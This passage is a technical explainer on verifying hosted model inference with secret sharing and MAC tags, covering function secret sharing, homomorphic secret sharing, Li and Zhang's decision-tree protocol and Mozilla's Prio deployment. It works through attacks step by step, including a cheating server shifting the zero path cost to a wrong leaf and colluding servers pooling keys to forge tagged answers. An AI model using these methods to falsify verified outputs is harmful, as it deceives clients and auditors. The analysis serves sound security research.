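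To tag the result, the dealer adds a second column, in which every entry is $A$ times the entry in the first. Row 89 might then hold 40 and 20 in server 0's table, and 47 and 10 in server 1's. These are the shares from the start of this section, so server 0 would have the same difficulty changing the 7 to a 9.

A table for 61-bit numbers would have more than two billion billion rows, but FSS keys compress it. The basic building block is a function that is zero everywhere except at one secret point, where it takes a chosen value. Each server starts from a random seed and expands it into a binary tree of random-looking numbers, turning left or right according to the bits of the public input. Both keys contain the same correction for each level of the tree. Once the input leaves the path to the secret point, these corrections make the two servers' numbers identical, so they cancel. If the input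 stays on the path to the end, the numbers remain different, and a last correction makes the difference equal to the chosen value. In Xue and colleagues' design, such a key for a 61-bit input takes 1,016 bytes. Comparisons use related keys for a function that is zero on one side of a secret threshold.

These keys produce shares without tags. Xue and colleagues say the direct way to add tags is to build a second tree with the same secret point and $A$ times the original value at that point. This second tree is the compressed form of the second column. Xue and colleagues describe Shark's dealer as issuing authenticated FSS keys and the other tagged random numbers that the servers use up.

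The servers also have to check the masked input $x + r$, which is 89 here. If server 0 misreports its share of $x + r$, both servers read the wrong row, and every entry in that row has a valid tag. The masked inputs therefore have their own tags. Xue and colleagues require the servers to check these tags before the next step uses the inputs, because a late check can leak private data. If a server shifts $x$ slightly just before a ReLU, the sign changes only when $x$ is close to zero, so a server that can see whether the output changes learns something about $x$.

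### What the dealer has to get right

The dealer doesn't need to see the weights or the client's request, only the sequence of operations, so that it can prepare the right keys for each. But the guarantee depends on the dealer preparing correct material and keeping the masks and $A$ secret. A wrong triple or a key for the wrong function leads to a wrong answer with a valid tag. A server that learned the masks could read the client's data, and one that learned $A$ could forge any answer. A dealer who secretly works with one server therefore defeats the scheme, even if the two servers never communicate outside the protocol.

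In the instructions for *Shark*, Gupta and colleagues' code, the user tests a model by first running the program in a separate key-generation role on both machines, then starting it again as server 0 on one and server 1 on the other. This is fine for measuring speed, but in a real service, a machine that had generated the keys could know every secret the tags depend on. Someone else would have to generate the keys and deliver fresh ones for every request.

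SPDZ replaces the dealer with a preliminary protocol in which the parties produce triples together under encryption. A cheating party can still introduce an error, so that $c = ab + \Delta$. The parties therefore sacrifice a second triple to test the first. They pick a random number $t$ and combine the two triples so that the result is $t\Delta - \Delta'$, where $\Delta'$ is the error in the second triple. If the first triple is wrong, the result is zero for only one value of $t$, so the cheater again has a $1/p$ chance of going undetected. Producing FSS keys without a dealer is harder, because the two servers have to build each tree together, level by level, without learning where its secret point lies.

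### Smaller keys, and ways to replace the dealer

Most of the recent work makes the keys smaller or relies less on the dealer. Grotto, a protocol from 2023, has comparison keys half the usual size, but it is secure only against semi-honest servers, and *Shark* reports that nobody knew how to extend it to malicious ones. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tagged comparison function built on a tree whose branches are correlated, and it keeps Grotto's smaller keys. The system covers ReLU, rounding and curves pieced together from polynomials, and it has run BERT and GPT models. On the base version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, it needs two thirds less communication than Shark and is faster. An accepted answer means the same as it does in Shark.

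Xue and colleagues keep a dealer but move it into a protected hardware module inside each server. The module generates the masks, triples and keys on the spot and checks the results that the rest of the machine returns. It has no command for tagging a number that the machine supplies. If it did, a dishonest operator could submit any answer and get a valid tag for it. The drawback of this design is that everyone has to trust the modules, which can see the client's data.

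*Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFSS, a protocol that aims to remove the dealer. The two servers jointly generate a key whose output is the pair $f(x)$ and $\Lambda f(x)$, where $\Lambda$ is a secret number that serves the same purpose as $A$, so every evaluation comes with its tag. The servers also test that the key encodes a function of the agreed kind. Xue, Liu and colleagues injected 1,400 deviations of seven types into key generation. The protocol rejected every deviation of six types. It rejected the seventh type in 105 of 200 trials, exactly those in which a certain secret bit was 1. An attacker can therefore learn that bit by watching whether the protocol aborts, and the security proof allows for this.

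Shared computations can also be checked without tags. *One Proof to Rule Them All* (Brüggemann, Nof and Schneider, 2026) keeps the dealer but has the parties produce a single joint proof at the end that they all multiplied correctly. The method works with numbers that wrap around at a power of two, as they do in processors. For a million multiplications in 30 layers, the proof added 0.7% to the communication needed without any check.

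### What an accepted answer means

If the check passes, the answer is the agreed program's output on the shared inputs, except with the tiny probability that a cheating server guessed luckily. This assumes that at most one of the two servers cheats and that any dealer is honest.

The agreed program is a fixed list of additions, multiplications, comparisons and rounding steps, and it rarely matches the program a provider runs on its ordinary machines. It represents fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of digits, and systems of this kind approximate smooth functions such as GeLU with piecewise polynomials. An auditor would have to include these choices in the declaration, or show separately that they make little difference, before treating a checked answer as the declared model's answer.

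The weights are shared inputs, like the client's request. In SPDZ, a party that wants to enter a weight $x$ first learns a random number $r$ that the servers already hold in tagged shares. The party announces $x - r$, and the servers add this public number to their shares of $r$, which gives them tagged shares of $x$. This works for any $x$ the party chooses, so a 5 entered in place of the declared 7 also gets a correct tag.

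## Verified computation on shares without contact between the servers

In SPDZ and Shark, the servers exchange messages whenever they multiply or compare secret values, but the two clouds in Li and Zhang's protocol never contact each other. Avoiding contact saves time when the data centres are far apart. Li and Zhang argue that it also makes collusion less likely, since neither cloud needs to know that the other is involved. Each cloud then has to multiply, compare and tag secret numbers on its own, which homomorphic secret sharing (HSS) makes possible. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai introduced HSS in 2016, in *Breaking the Circuit Size Barrier for Secure Computation Under DDH*.

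An HSS scheme consists of three algorithms:

1. Setup produces a public key and two secret evaluation keys, one for each server.
2. Input uses the public key to turn a number $x$ into a ciphertext $C_x$, an encrypted copy that neither server can read. Both servers get the same ciphertext.
3. Eval takes one server's evaluation key, the ciphertexts and a program $P$, and produces that server's share of the program's output. The shares satisfy $y_1 - y_0 = P(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$.

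Anyone who has the public key can run Input, so the hospital can encrypt its tree months before the patient encrypts a health record. In Li and Zhang's basic version, a trusted party runs Setup, but they say a different choice of encryption removes the need for a trusted party.

### Which products the servers can compute

During Eval, numbers come in two forms. An input value $x$ is encrypted as a ciphertext $C_x$ before the computation starts. A memory value is an intermediate result $y$, and each server holds a share of $y$ and a share of $y$ times the secret decryption key. If the servers each decrypted $C_x$ with a share of the key, they would get shares of $x$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they decrypt $C_x$ with their shares of $y$ times the key instead, and get shares of $xy$.

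One factor of every product therefore has to be a ciphertext. The servers can multiply an input value by a memory value, which gives another memory value, but they cannot multiply two memory values. They can add any values of the same form. Cryptographers call programs that follow these rules restricted-multiplication straight-line (RMS) programs, where "straight-line" means a fixed list of steps without branches.

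The rule allows powers and long products, but it can make them slow to compute. A program would normally compute $x^{1024}$ by squaring ten times. An RMS program can't square its intermediate results, so it has to multiply by $C_x$ 1,023 times. RMS programs work well for formulas that are not deeply nested and for branching programs, which are flowcharts of simple tests. A decision tree is one example.

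Neural networks fit less well. The weights are input values, so the servers can multiply them by the request in the first layer and by intermediate results in later layers. But between layers, the network applies a function such as ReLU, which compares an intermediate result with zero. The comparison method described below needs each bit of the number as a ciphertext, and nobody has encrypted the bits of an intermediate result. The attention layers in language models also fit poorly, because they multiply pairs of vectors that the model has computed from the request, and both vectors consist of memory values.

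Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, got around this with Otak, a system that uses HSS only to prepare Beaver triples for the matrix products and uses function secret sharing for steps such as ReLU. Otak ran ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, across AWS and Azure. However, its servers exchange messages, and it has no tags because it assumes the servers are semi-honest. HSS built on fully homomorphic encryption can handle any program, but computing with that encryption is much slower.

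### How the servers evaluate a hidden tree

Li and Zhang's protocol, PVODTE, evaluates a decision tree. Each node compares one feature of the client's record with a threshold, for example whether blood pressure is above 140. The path goes left if the feature is above the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf with a label. The servers must not learn the path, so they evaluate every node, and the provider pads the tree with dummy nodes until all leaves are at the same depth.

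The client has to give each node the right feature without learning which feature the node tests. For each node, the provider publishes a row of encrypted bits, one per feature, with a 1 for the feature the node tests and 0 for the others. For each bit position, the client adds the row's ciphertexts for the features in its record that have a 1 in that position. The sum encrypts 1 if the tested feature has a 1 there and 0 otherwise. The servers could instead select the feature by multiplication, but that would produce memory values, and the comparison needs ciphertexts.

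Li and Zhang note that the client can skip features whose bit is 0. Doing only that exposes the client's data, because the sum then depends only on published ciphertexts and the client's bits. With 13 features, a server could try all 8,192 possible sums until one matched and learn that bit of every feature. The client can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero to each sum, but the published algorithm does not include this step.

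The servers compare a feature with a threshold bit by bit, starting from the lowest bit. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the lowest $i$ bits of the feature form a larger number than those of the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ be the next bit of the feature and $b$ the next bit of the threshold. With $c_0 = 0$,

$$c_{i+1} = a(1-b) + c_i\,[ab + (1-a)(1-b)].$$

The first term is 1 if the feature has the larger bit in the new position. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two bits are equal, in which case the earlier result stands. Every product can be arranged so that one factor is a ciphertext. With Li and Zhang's rearrangement, a comparison of $t$-bit numbers takes $4t - 2$ multiplications, or 38 for the ten-bit numbers in their experiments.

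For example, a feature might be 6 (110 in binary) and its threshold 5 (101). In the lowest position, the feature has 0 and the threshold has 1, so $c_1 = 0$. In the next position, the feature has 1 and the threshold has 0, so $c_2 = 1$. The top bits are equal, so $c_3 = c_2 = 1$, which means 6 is greater than 5.

The servers now have shares of one comparison result per node and need to find the correct leaf. They give every branch a cost, which is 0 if the comparison selects that branch and 1 if it doesn't. A leaf's path cost $pc_i$ is the sum of the branch costs from the root to that leaf, so only the correct leaf has a path cost of 0.

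If the client saw all the path costs and labels, it would learn a lot about the tree. For each leaf $i$, the servers therefore generate two pseudorandom masks, $r_i$ and $s_i$, from a key that they share, and compute

$$pc_i^* = r_i \cdot pc_i, \qquad v_i^* = v_i + s_i \cdot pc_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the leaf's label. At the correct leaf, the masks are multiplied by zero, so the cost stays 0 and the label stays readable. At every other leaf, both numbers look random. The servers also put the leaves in a secret order that they both know.

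For each request, the client picks a fresh key $A$, encrypts it with Input and sends the ciphertext $C_A$ to both servers. As its last step, each server multiplies $C_A$ by the masked label without learning $A$, which gives the servers shares of the tag $w_i^* = A \cdot v_i^*$. The client combines the shares, finds the leaf whose cost is 0 and accepts its label if $A \cdot v_i^* = w_i^*$.

### A tree with two leaves

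Suppose the tree has one node, which tests whether a feature is above 5. Leaf 1 is for "yes" and has label 1, meaning "treat". Leaf 2 is for "no" and has label 2, meaning "do not treat". The patient's feature is 6, the client's key is 13, and the outputs wrap around at 101 as before.

| | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path cost | 0 | 1 |
| Masks $r_i$ and $s_i$ | 17 and 33 | 40 and 60 |
| Masked cost | 17 × 0 = 0 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
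| Masked label | 1 + 33 × 0 = 1 | 2 + 60 × 1 = 62 |
| Tag | 13 × 1 = 13 | 13 × 62 = 806, which wraps to 99 |

The servers hold only shares of the last three rows. For the masked costs, server 0 might hold 70 and 25, and server 1 might hold 70 and 65. The client subtracts and gets 0 and 40, so it reads the label at leaf 1. The label is 1, the tag is 13, and 13 × 1 = 13, so the client accepts "treat". The client learns nothing about the other label from the 62 at leaf 2.

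Leaf 2's tag is also valid, even though 62 is not a label. The servers tag every masked label because they don't know which one the client will read.

### The trees Li and Zhang tested

Li and Zhang ran the protocol on five trees and compared it with the best earlier two-server protocol, which assumes semi-honest servers and gives the client no way to check the answer. They used one workstation and simulated the network between the servers. The times below are for one request. PVODTE takes the same time on either network because its servers don't communicate.

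| Data | Height | Nodes | PVODTE | Earlier protocol, distant servers | Earlier protocol, local network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 3 | 15 | 2.3 s | 3.4 s | 0.08 s |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 511 | 38 s | 67 s | 0.1 s |
| Housing | 13 | 16,383 | 20 min | 42 min | 1.8 s |
| Spam | 17 | 262,143 | 5.3 h | 13 h | 31 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 2.1 million | 43 h | 111 h | 4.5 min |

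Li and Zhang measured PVODTE as 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast as the earlier protocol when a message and its reply take 160 milliseconds, though they give a figure of 2.7 in their introduction. PVODTE is faster only when the round trip takes more than about 80 milliseconds, roughly the time for one across the Atlantic. On a local network it is 28 to 670 times slower. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of nodes, and the servers must evaluate them all.

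The other headline figure, 20 times less communication, comes only from the MNIST tree, which Li and Zhang include as a stress test. For the other four trees, their totals show a reduction of 1.1 to 2.3 times. Even these reductions may be overstated. Li and Zhang report that the upload for the heart-disease tree takes 0.057 seconds on a 58-megabit connection, or about 410 kilobytes, but their communication total for the whole request is 213 kilobytes. The total therefore seems to include the upload to only one of the two servers. With both uploads included, PVODTE needs more communication than the earlier protocol for the three smallest trees, and its advantage on MNIST falls to about ten times.

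The burden also shifts to the client. For a request to the housing tree, the client uploads about 246 megabytes to each server, compared with less than a kilobyte in the earlier protocol. Before its first request, the client must download the encrypted rows for feature selection, which total 319 megabytes for the housing tree and 22 gigabytes for the spam tree.

The tags add only 3 to 4% to the running time, because the servers need one extra multiplication per leaf and nearly all the computation is in the comparisons.

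### Moving the zero to the wrong leaf

PVODTE tags the labels but not the path costs. Li and Zhang think the costs don't need tags because a server doesn't know which cost is zero. According to their proof, the masked cost at a wrong leaf is random, so a cheating server could make it zero only by guessing a random number.

The masked cost is random to the client, but not to the servers. Both servers must multiply their shares by the same masks, so the protocol gives them both the key that generates the masks. Each server knows every $r_i$, and the only part of the masked cost it doesn't know is the path cost, a whole number no larger than the height of the tree. Li and Zhang don't discuss the attack described next, but it follows directly from their published algorithm.

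In the two-leaf tree, server 0 adds the two masks, 17 and 40, to its shares of the costs of leaf 1 and leaf 2. Its shares go from 70 and 25 to 87 and 65, while server 1 still returns 70 and 65. The client gets 70 − 87 = −17, which wraps to 84, for leaf 1, and 65 − 65 = 0 for leaf 2. It therefore reads the masked label at leaf 2, which is 62. 13 × 62 wraps to 99, which matches the tag there, so the client accepts 62 as its diagnosis.

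Server 0 did not need information about which leaf was correct. If the feature had been 4, the masked costs would have been 17 and 0, and the same additions would have turned them into 0 and −40, again moving the zero to the wrong leaf.

The attack works on larger trees too. In a tree of height $h$, server 0 adds $h \cdot r_i$ to its share for every leaf, and the client gets

$$r_i \cdot pc_i - h \cdot r_i = r_i\,(pc_i - h).$$

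This is zero only where the path cost is $h$. Only one leaf has that cost, the one reached by taking the wrong branch at every node. The client finds a single zero, as it would in an honest run, and the label there has a valid tag because server 0 has not changed either one.

The attack is limited because the accepted value, $v_i + h \cdot s_i$, is meaningless. To turn it into the real label of the wrong leaf, server 0 would have to subtract $h \cdot s_i$ from the value and $A \cdot h \cdot s_i$ from the tag. It knows $s_i$ but not $A$, so the tag prevents a server from choosing the answer. But the client can still accept a wrong answer, contrary to Li and Zhang's theorem.

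A client that knows the possible labels can catch the attack with a range check. In the example, the only labels are 1 and 2, so the client would reject 62. Li and Zhang's outputs are 128 bits long, so if there are ten valid labels and the masks are spread over the whole range, a masked value has about a 1 in $3 \times 10^{37}$ chance of matching a label. The check is useless if almost any number could be a valid label, for instance if the leaves contain long random-looking identifiers.

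Tagging the path costs would let the client detect the attack whatever the labels are. The servers would multiply each masked cost by $C_A$, as they already do with the labels. In the example, leaf 2's cost would have the tag 13 × 40 = 520, which wraps to 15. After the attack, the client would see a cost of 0 with a tag of 15 and reject it. To pass the check, server 0 would have to shift the tag by 13 × 40 without knowing the 13. Tagging the costs takes one more multiplication per leaf, so it should add about as much to the running time as the existing tags do.

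The client should check the tags of all the leaves, not only the one it reads. Suppose server 0 adds 1 only to its share of leaf 1's cost. If leaf 1 is correct, the client finds no zero and rejects. If leaf 2 is correct, the client finds the zero there and accepts. If server 0 can see whether the client rejects, perhaps because the client resends its request, it learns which leaf the patient reached. If the client instead rejects when any tag fails, it rejects in both cases and server 0 learns nothing.

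The paper's supplement covers only another way to select features, and no later version appears to have changed the proof. The published code might handle the masks differently from the published algorithm. But as the paper describes the protocol, an accepted answer doesn't guarantee that the servers computed correctly, even if only one of them cheats. The repair adds little overhead, so the fault is in this protocol, not in tags or HSS generally.

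### Tags on every step, and dishonest inputs

Li and Zhang also built a version that tags every intermediate result, including the path costs. It uses a scheme from *An Algebraic Framework for Silent Preprocessing with Trustless Setup and Active Security* (2022), by Abram, Damgård and colleagues. A trusted party picks $A$, gives it to the client and gives each server a share of it. Tagging each memory value doubles its size, and the servers took about twice as long. Li and Zhang also object that all clients have to use the same $A$, so a single client that passes it to a server ends the protection for everyone.

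Both versions assume that whoever encrypts the inputs is honest. *Malicious Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Applications to DV-NIZK and More* (Capitão, Dahari-Garbian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its setting, two parties both supply inputs and compute on them, and either may generate its key wrongly, encrypt its input wrongly or return a false result. Hosted AI can resemble this setting, since the company that encrypts the weights might also run one of the servers.

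To detect false results, they use a check that many HSS schemes already contain. In these schemes, the decryption key is a list of numbers that begins with 1, and the two output shares add up to the result times that list. Suppose the key is (1, 13) and the result is a single bit. Honest shares add up to (1, 13) if the result is 1 and to (0, 0) if it is 0. To turn a 0 into a 1, a server has to add 1 to the first number and 13 to the second, so the 13 serves the same purpose as $A$ and the servers need no separate tag.

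In Capitão and colleagues' setting, neither party knows the whole key, and a party that revealed its full output share could expose the key. When the parties know which result they want to confirm, each multiplies that result by its share of the key, subtracts the product from its output share, and reveals only the difference. The two differences add up to zero if the result is correct. This works best for results with few possible values. Their main construction produces a single bit, and they leave large outputs as an open problem.

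Each party attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its keys and ciphertexts, which shows that it generated them properly without revealing what they contain. The work these proofs require doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The proof shows that a ciphertext contains some valid number, but not that this number is the declared weight.

### Evaluation errors

HSS servers sometimes get a wrong result even when the inputs are properly generated and both servers follow the protocol. In Boyle and colleagues' scheme, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, which the designer can reduce but not bring to zero. A client that checks a tag would mistake such an error for cheating.

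The errors come from a step after each multiplication. The multiplication leaves the servers with shares that wrap around at one number, but the next step needs shares that wrap around at a larger one. In the lattice-based schemes that Capitão and colleagues use to explain this, the servers keep their shares and treat them as ordinary whole numbers. This usually works. For example, if numbers run from −50 to 50 and wrap around at 101, a secret of 7 could be split into the shares 20 and −13, which add up to 7 with or without wrapping. But it could also be split into −47 and −47, which add up to 7 only with wrapping. Without wrapping, they add up to −94, and the servers continue the calculation with that wrong number.

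For a secret of 7, this happens with seven of the 101 possible pairs of shares. With a wrapping point hundreds of digits long and a small secret, random shares almost never fail. But the shares depend on the ciphertext, and a cheating party that has seen its own evaluation key can try many encryptions of its input until its share is close to −50 or 50. Capitão and colleagues say the attacker can then cause errors up to 50% of the time, because it only has to guess whether the secret is positive or negative. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help, because the attacker's ciphertext is valid.

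The honest party could stop whenever its own share is close to the edge. But whether it stops would depend on the intermediate results, so an attacker watching for a stop could learn something about the other party's data.

Abram and colleagues' solution is to randomise the shares again at each step with a hash function, which their security proof treats as a source of perfectly random numbers. To avoid that idealisation, Capitão and colleagues adapt a technique that Dwork and colleagues developed for ordinary encryption in 2004. Setup publishes a long random string for each ciphertext. The encrypting party picks only a short seed, expands it with a pseudorandom generator and combines the result with the published string. This leaves the attacker far fewer encryptions to choose from. If the original error rate is small enough, then for almost every choice of published strings, no combination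 of seed and input causes an error.

The error rate has to be extremely small for this to work, so the numbers in the computation have to be extremely large. For $n$ inputs of $N$ bits each, a security level of $\lambda$ bits (usually 128) and a program with $|f|$ multiplications, Capitão and colleagues suggest a wrapping point of about

$$p = 2^{4\lambda + n(N+\lambda)} \cdot |f|$$

for one lattice-based scheme, and the square of that for its ciphertexts. With 100 one-bit inputs, $p$ is already more than 13,000 bits long. It always has more bits than all the inputs together. If a provider entered 70 billion eight-bit weights as secret inputs, every number in the computation would take up more than 70 gigabytes, so a two-server protocol for a large language model would have to rely on the hash function or avoid this kind of HSS.

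## What non-collusion means and when it fails

Secret shares and tags protect the client only if the two servers do not collude, meaning that they neither pool their secrets nor coordinate their cheating. The proof for Li and Zhang's protocol shows that the client will notice a wrong answer if one server cheats and the other is honest. The proof does not cover two servers that cheat without contacting each other, and whether the tag catches them depends on how they cheat.

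In the earlier example, server 0 holds 40 and 20, server 1 holds 47 and 10, and the client's key $A$ is 13. Suppose server 0 lowers its 40 to 38 and server 1 raises its 47 to 48. The answer changes from 7 to 10, so the tag would have to change by 3 × 13 = 39. Neither server has the key, so they can't compute this change, and the client rejects the answer.

But if both servers double everything they return, the client gets 94 − 80 = 14 as the answer and 20 − 40 = −20 as the tag, which wraps to 81. Since 13 × 14 also wraps to 81, the client accepts. It also accepts if both servers skip the work and return only zeros, because 13 × 0 = 0. In general, if server 0 multiplies its numbers by $k_0$ and server 1 by $k_1$, the check passes only when $k_0 = k_1$, except by coincidence. The servers can do this without knowing anything about $A$ or exchanging any messages.

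Two colluding servers can change the whole program in the same way. For example, if the model has the single weight 7 and the request is 6, both servers can multiply correctly and then subtract twice the request. The answer is 42 − 12 = 30 and its tag is $42A - 12A = 30A$, so the client accepts 30, which is the answer a model with weight 5 would have given. A valid tag shows that the two servers' results are consistent with each other. The client can conclude that they ran the right program only if at least one of them is honest.

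| What the servers do | Client's data stays private | Tag exposes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One cheats and the other is honest | yes | yes |
| Both cheat in ways that don't match | yes | yes |
| Both make the same change but exchange no secrets | yes | no |
| Both pool their secrets | no | no |

The table ignores lucky guesses and assumes that the protocol tags everything the client relies on, which Li and Zhang's does not.

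### Pooling the evaluation keys

Servers that exchange secrets can choose the answer. In Li and Zhang's protocol, each server has its own evaluation key, and both have $C_A$, the ciphertext of the client's MAC key. Two colluding clouds could proceed as follows:

1. Each server converts $C_A$ into a share of $A$, using the protocol's ordinary conversion step. Server 0 might get 30 and server 1 might get 43.
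2. They subtract one share from the other and have $A = 13$.
3. They do the same with the ciphertexts of the tree and of the patient's record, and learn the correct diagnosis.
4. Server 0 shifts its share of the label by the amount they want, and its share of the tag by 13 times as much.

In the two-leaf tree from the previous section, the correct leaf had the label 1 ("treat") and the tag 13. Server 0 lowers its share of the label by 1 and its share of the tag by 13. The client gets the label 2 ("do not treat") and the tag 26, and accepts the result. A range check would not catch this, because 2 is a valid label.

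Choosing a fresh $A$ for every request doesn't help either, because the client encrypts each one under the same public key. Once the servers exchange their evaluation keys, they can read every later request and every earlier one they have kept. In SPDZ, where the servers hold shares of $A$ itself, they only have to subtract one share from the other to recover $A$.

The client sees nothing unusual in any of this. In *More is Merrier*, Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied collusion in private information retrieval, where a client looks up a database entry without revealing which one. They point out that servers can collude over anonymous channels without recognising each other. They also assume that a server could fabricate the record of such a conversation by itself, in which case a leaked transcript would not prove that the servers colluded.

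### One provider behind both servers

Two machines with the same operator count as one party, since the operator can read both evaluation keys. This can be true even when the machines are in different clouds. If an AI provider rents one machine from AWS and another from Azure and installs the protocol's software on both, it can copy both keys, even if Amazon and Microsoft never share information about this customer. Nawaz and colleagues controlled both machines when they ran Otak across these two clouds, as is normal in an experiment.

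The clouds could instead run the software themselves and keep the keys from the provider. But the provider, as their customer, could still send both of them the same altered program. Each cloud would run it without learning any secret, and the tags would match.

The key setup matters just as much, because whoever generates both evaluation keys can keep copies. Suppose the provider runs the setup and operates server 0, while an honest outsider operates server 1. The provider can use its copy of server 1's key and the ciphertexts that both servers receive to calculate everything server 1 will return. It can therefore recover $A$ and forge an answer without the outsider's help or knowledge. Li and Zhang's variant without a trusted party prevents this, but only if different organisations control the two servers.

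The client's software is another weak point, because if the provider's own app picks $A$, it could pass $A$ to a server. For the non-collusion assumption to hold in hosted AI, someone other than the provider, perhaps an auditor, would have to control at least one server and its key, and the client would need software that keeps $A$ secret.

### Separate companies that don't know about each other

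Li and Zhang call collusion between independent companies such as AWS and Azure unlikely, but they offer no evidence. Their judgment is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tree, because two large competitors would risk their reputations and gain little from a patient's record. It is less reasonable when the threat is legal compulsion, since both companies are American and the same court could order both to hand over their keys.

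Li and Zhang also rely on the clouds not knowing about each other, but that secret is difficult to keep. Every client sends its request to both servers, so an employee of one cloud could locate the other server by signing up as a client. The company that hired both clouds knows about both from the start, and in hosted AI that is the company under suspicion.

### Fines and rewards

Li and Zhang's remaining defence is to make collusion unprofitable, an idea they cite from Gong and colleagues, who introduce it with a game. In the simplest version, a host splits a random bit into two shares and gives one to each of two players. The first player to announce the bit correctly wins $2 and the other loses $4. A wrong guess also costs $4, so a blind guess loses $1 on average. If the players pool their shares, both know the bit and race to announce it. If each is equally likely to be first, each again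 loses $1 on average, so pooling pays only for a player who is sure to be faster.

In the real mechanism, the servers pay deposits, and everyone publishes commitments to the messages they send. A server that has colluded can report it by submitting something it learned from the pooled data, which a program on a blockchain checks against the commitments. The other server then pays a penalty $\lambda_p$ and loses its service fee $\lambda_s$. For one request, two servers and a secret worth $V$ to each of them, collusion does not pay if

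$$\lambda_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_p > V.$$

Colluding servers race to report each other, so each expects to pay half the penalty $\lambda_p$. If the secret is worth $V$, each colluder expects to be left with $V - \lambda_p/2$, while a server that doesn't collude earns the fee $\lambda_s$. If the secret is worth $100 and the fee is $1, the penalty has to be more than $198 to make collusion unprofitable.

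False reports need a deterrent too. The client sends a random companion query with each real one, and the servers cannot tell which is which. A server that already knew what the client wanted would be right about the real query and half the time about the companion, or 75% of the time overall. For such reports to lose money on average, the fine for a false report must be more than three times the reward for a true one.

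A service that answers requests indefinitely is harder to protect, because a server that reports its partner gives up all the secrets they could have stolen together later. Suppose a server values a payment that comes one request later at 99% of the same payment now. Future secrets worth $100 each then add up to

$$\frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99} \times 100 = 9{,}900$$

dollars, and the reward for reporting has to outweigh that loss. Gong and colleagues solve this by having the client pick its servers at random from a large pool. With 10,000 servers, a reporter rarely meets the same partner again, and the necessary reward falls to about $0.99. A fee of $1 and a penalty of $200 are then enough.

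If a protocol always uses the same two clouds, the pool has only two servers, and by the same formula the reward must exceed $9,900. The fee must be higher still, because otherwise a client could profit by helping one server frame the other. No client would pay that much per answer to protect a secret worth $100. The mechanism suits blockchains, where thousands of computers hold the same data, but it gives little support to a protocol that always uses AWS and Azure.

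The mechanism also works only if very few servers ignore financial incentives. If one of the 10,000 were malicious, a request to two random servers would reach it once in 5,000 times, far more often than the one-in-a-trillion failure rate in Gong and colleagues' example. The mechanism also requires evidence of a stolen secret. Two servers that run the same altered program haven't stolen one, so neither has anything to report.

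*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) is closer to an audit because it deals with wrong answers. In its setting, a client gives the same computation to two clouds and compares the results. A first contract imposes fines that make collusion less profitable than honesty. The clouds can respond with a secret contract, which *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) sets out in detail. The cloud that starts the collusion pays the other a bribe smaller than what it saves by skipping the computation. Each puts down a deposit, which it loses if it backs out. This makes collusion the most profitable choice again.

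The 2017 paper counters collusion with another contract, a traitor's contract, which gives each cloud a reason to distrust the other. Under it, one cloud reports the collusion to the client but still submits the agreed wrong result, so it does not lose its deposit under the clouds' secret contract.

All of this works only if the clouds have separate interests, and *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* explicitly assumes that the colluders are not a single company. Gong and colleagues consider coalitions whose members fully trust and never report each other. If both of a client's servers always belong to such a coalition, Gong and colleagues' formula gives an expected loss equal to the full value of the secret, whatever the penalty. An AI provider that controls both servers is such a coalition, and a provider that only hires two clouds could offer to pay their fines.

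### Who runs the servers for Firefox

Mozilla has relied on non-collusion in a deployed product, the Firefox browser. It wanted statistics about how the browser performs without collecting any individual's data, so it used Prio, a protocol by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford. The browser splits each number into shares and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all users, and the two sums together give the total.

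Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) describes a first test, on non-sensitive data, in which Mozilla ran both servers itself. Mozilla collected more than three million values in six weeks, and after it fixed one fault, the totals exactly matched those from its ordinary system. For real use, Mozilla wanted a third party involved so that users would not have to trust Mozilla alone, partly because someone might compel it to hand over data. In a later test, Mozilla again ran both servers and acknowledged that this did not meet Prio's requirement of two independent parties.

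Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that an outside partner, Divvi Up, would run one of the servers. Divvi Up is a project of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, a free issuer of website security certificates. According to Divvi Up, Mozilla runs the other server, receives both partial sums and combines them. This division of labour is part of the service, since ISRG's *Introducing Prio Services* makes subscribers responsible for finding the second server and Divvi Up lets them run it themselves.

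The company that wants the data is therefore one of the two parties, and users depend on the other to refuse any request for its shares. Mozilla argues that ISRG would refuse because it has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully. That is a sensible reason to trust a nonprofit whose main business is internet security, but users cannot check that ISRG does refuse, because the published totals would look the same if the two organisations pooled their shares.

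In a similar arrangement for hosted AI, the provider would run one server and an independent organisation would run the other. This is much more convincing than the provider renting two machines from different clouds. But the organisation would have to do half of every model computation, which is far more work than adding up numbers. It would also have to check for itself which program it runs, because if it accepted whatever program the provider sent, the tags would match even if the provider had altered the program.

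### Correct answers from colluding servers

Tags fail against colluding servers because the servers can together reconstruct the secret the tags depend on. A check that doesn't depend on such a secret can still work when the servers collude. *Publicly auditable secure multi-party computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ with such a check. Anyone with the public record of the computation can check the result, even if they took no part in the computation and every server cheated.

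The extension uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number $x$, someone picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$$\mathrm{Com}(x) = g^x h^r,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are fixed public numbers. The random $r$ hides $x$ completely. Opening the same commitment to a different number would require knowing which power of $g$ equals $h$, and the arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work that out. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so an outsider can follow additions without seeing the numbers.

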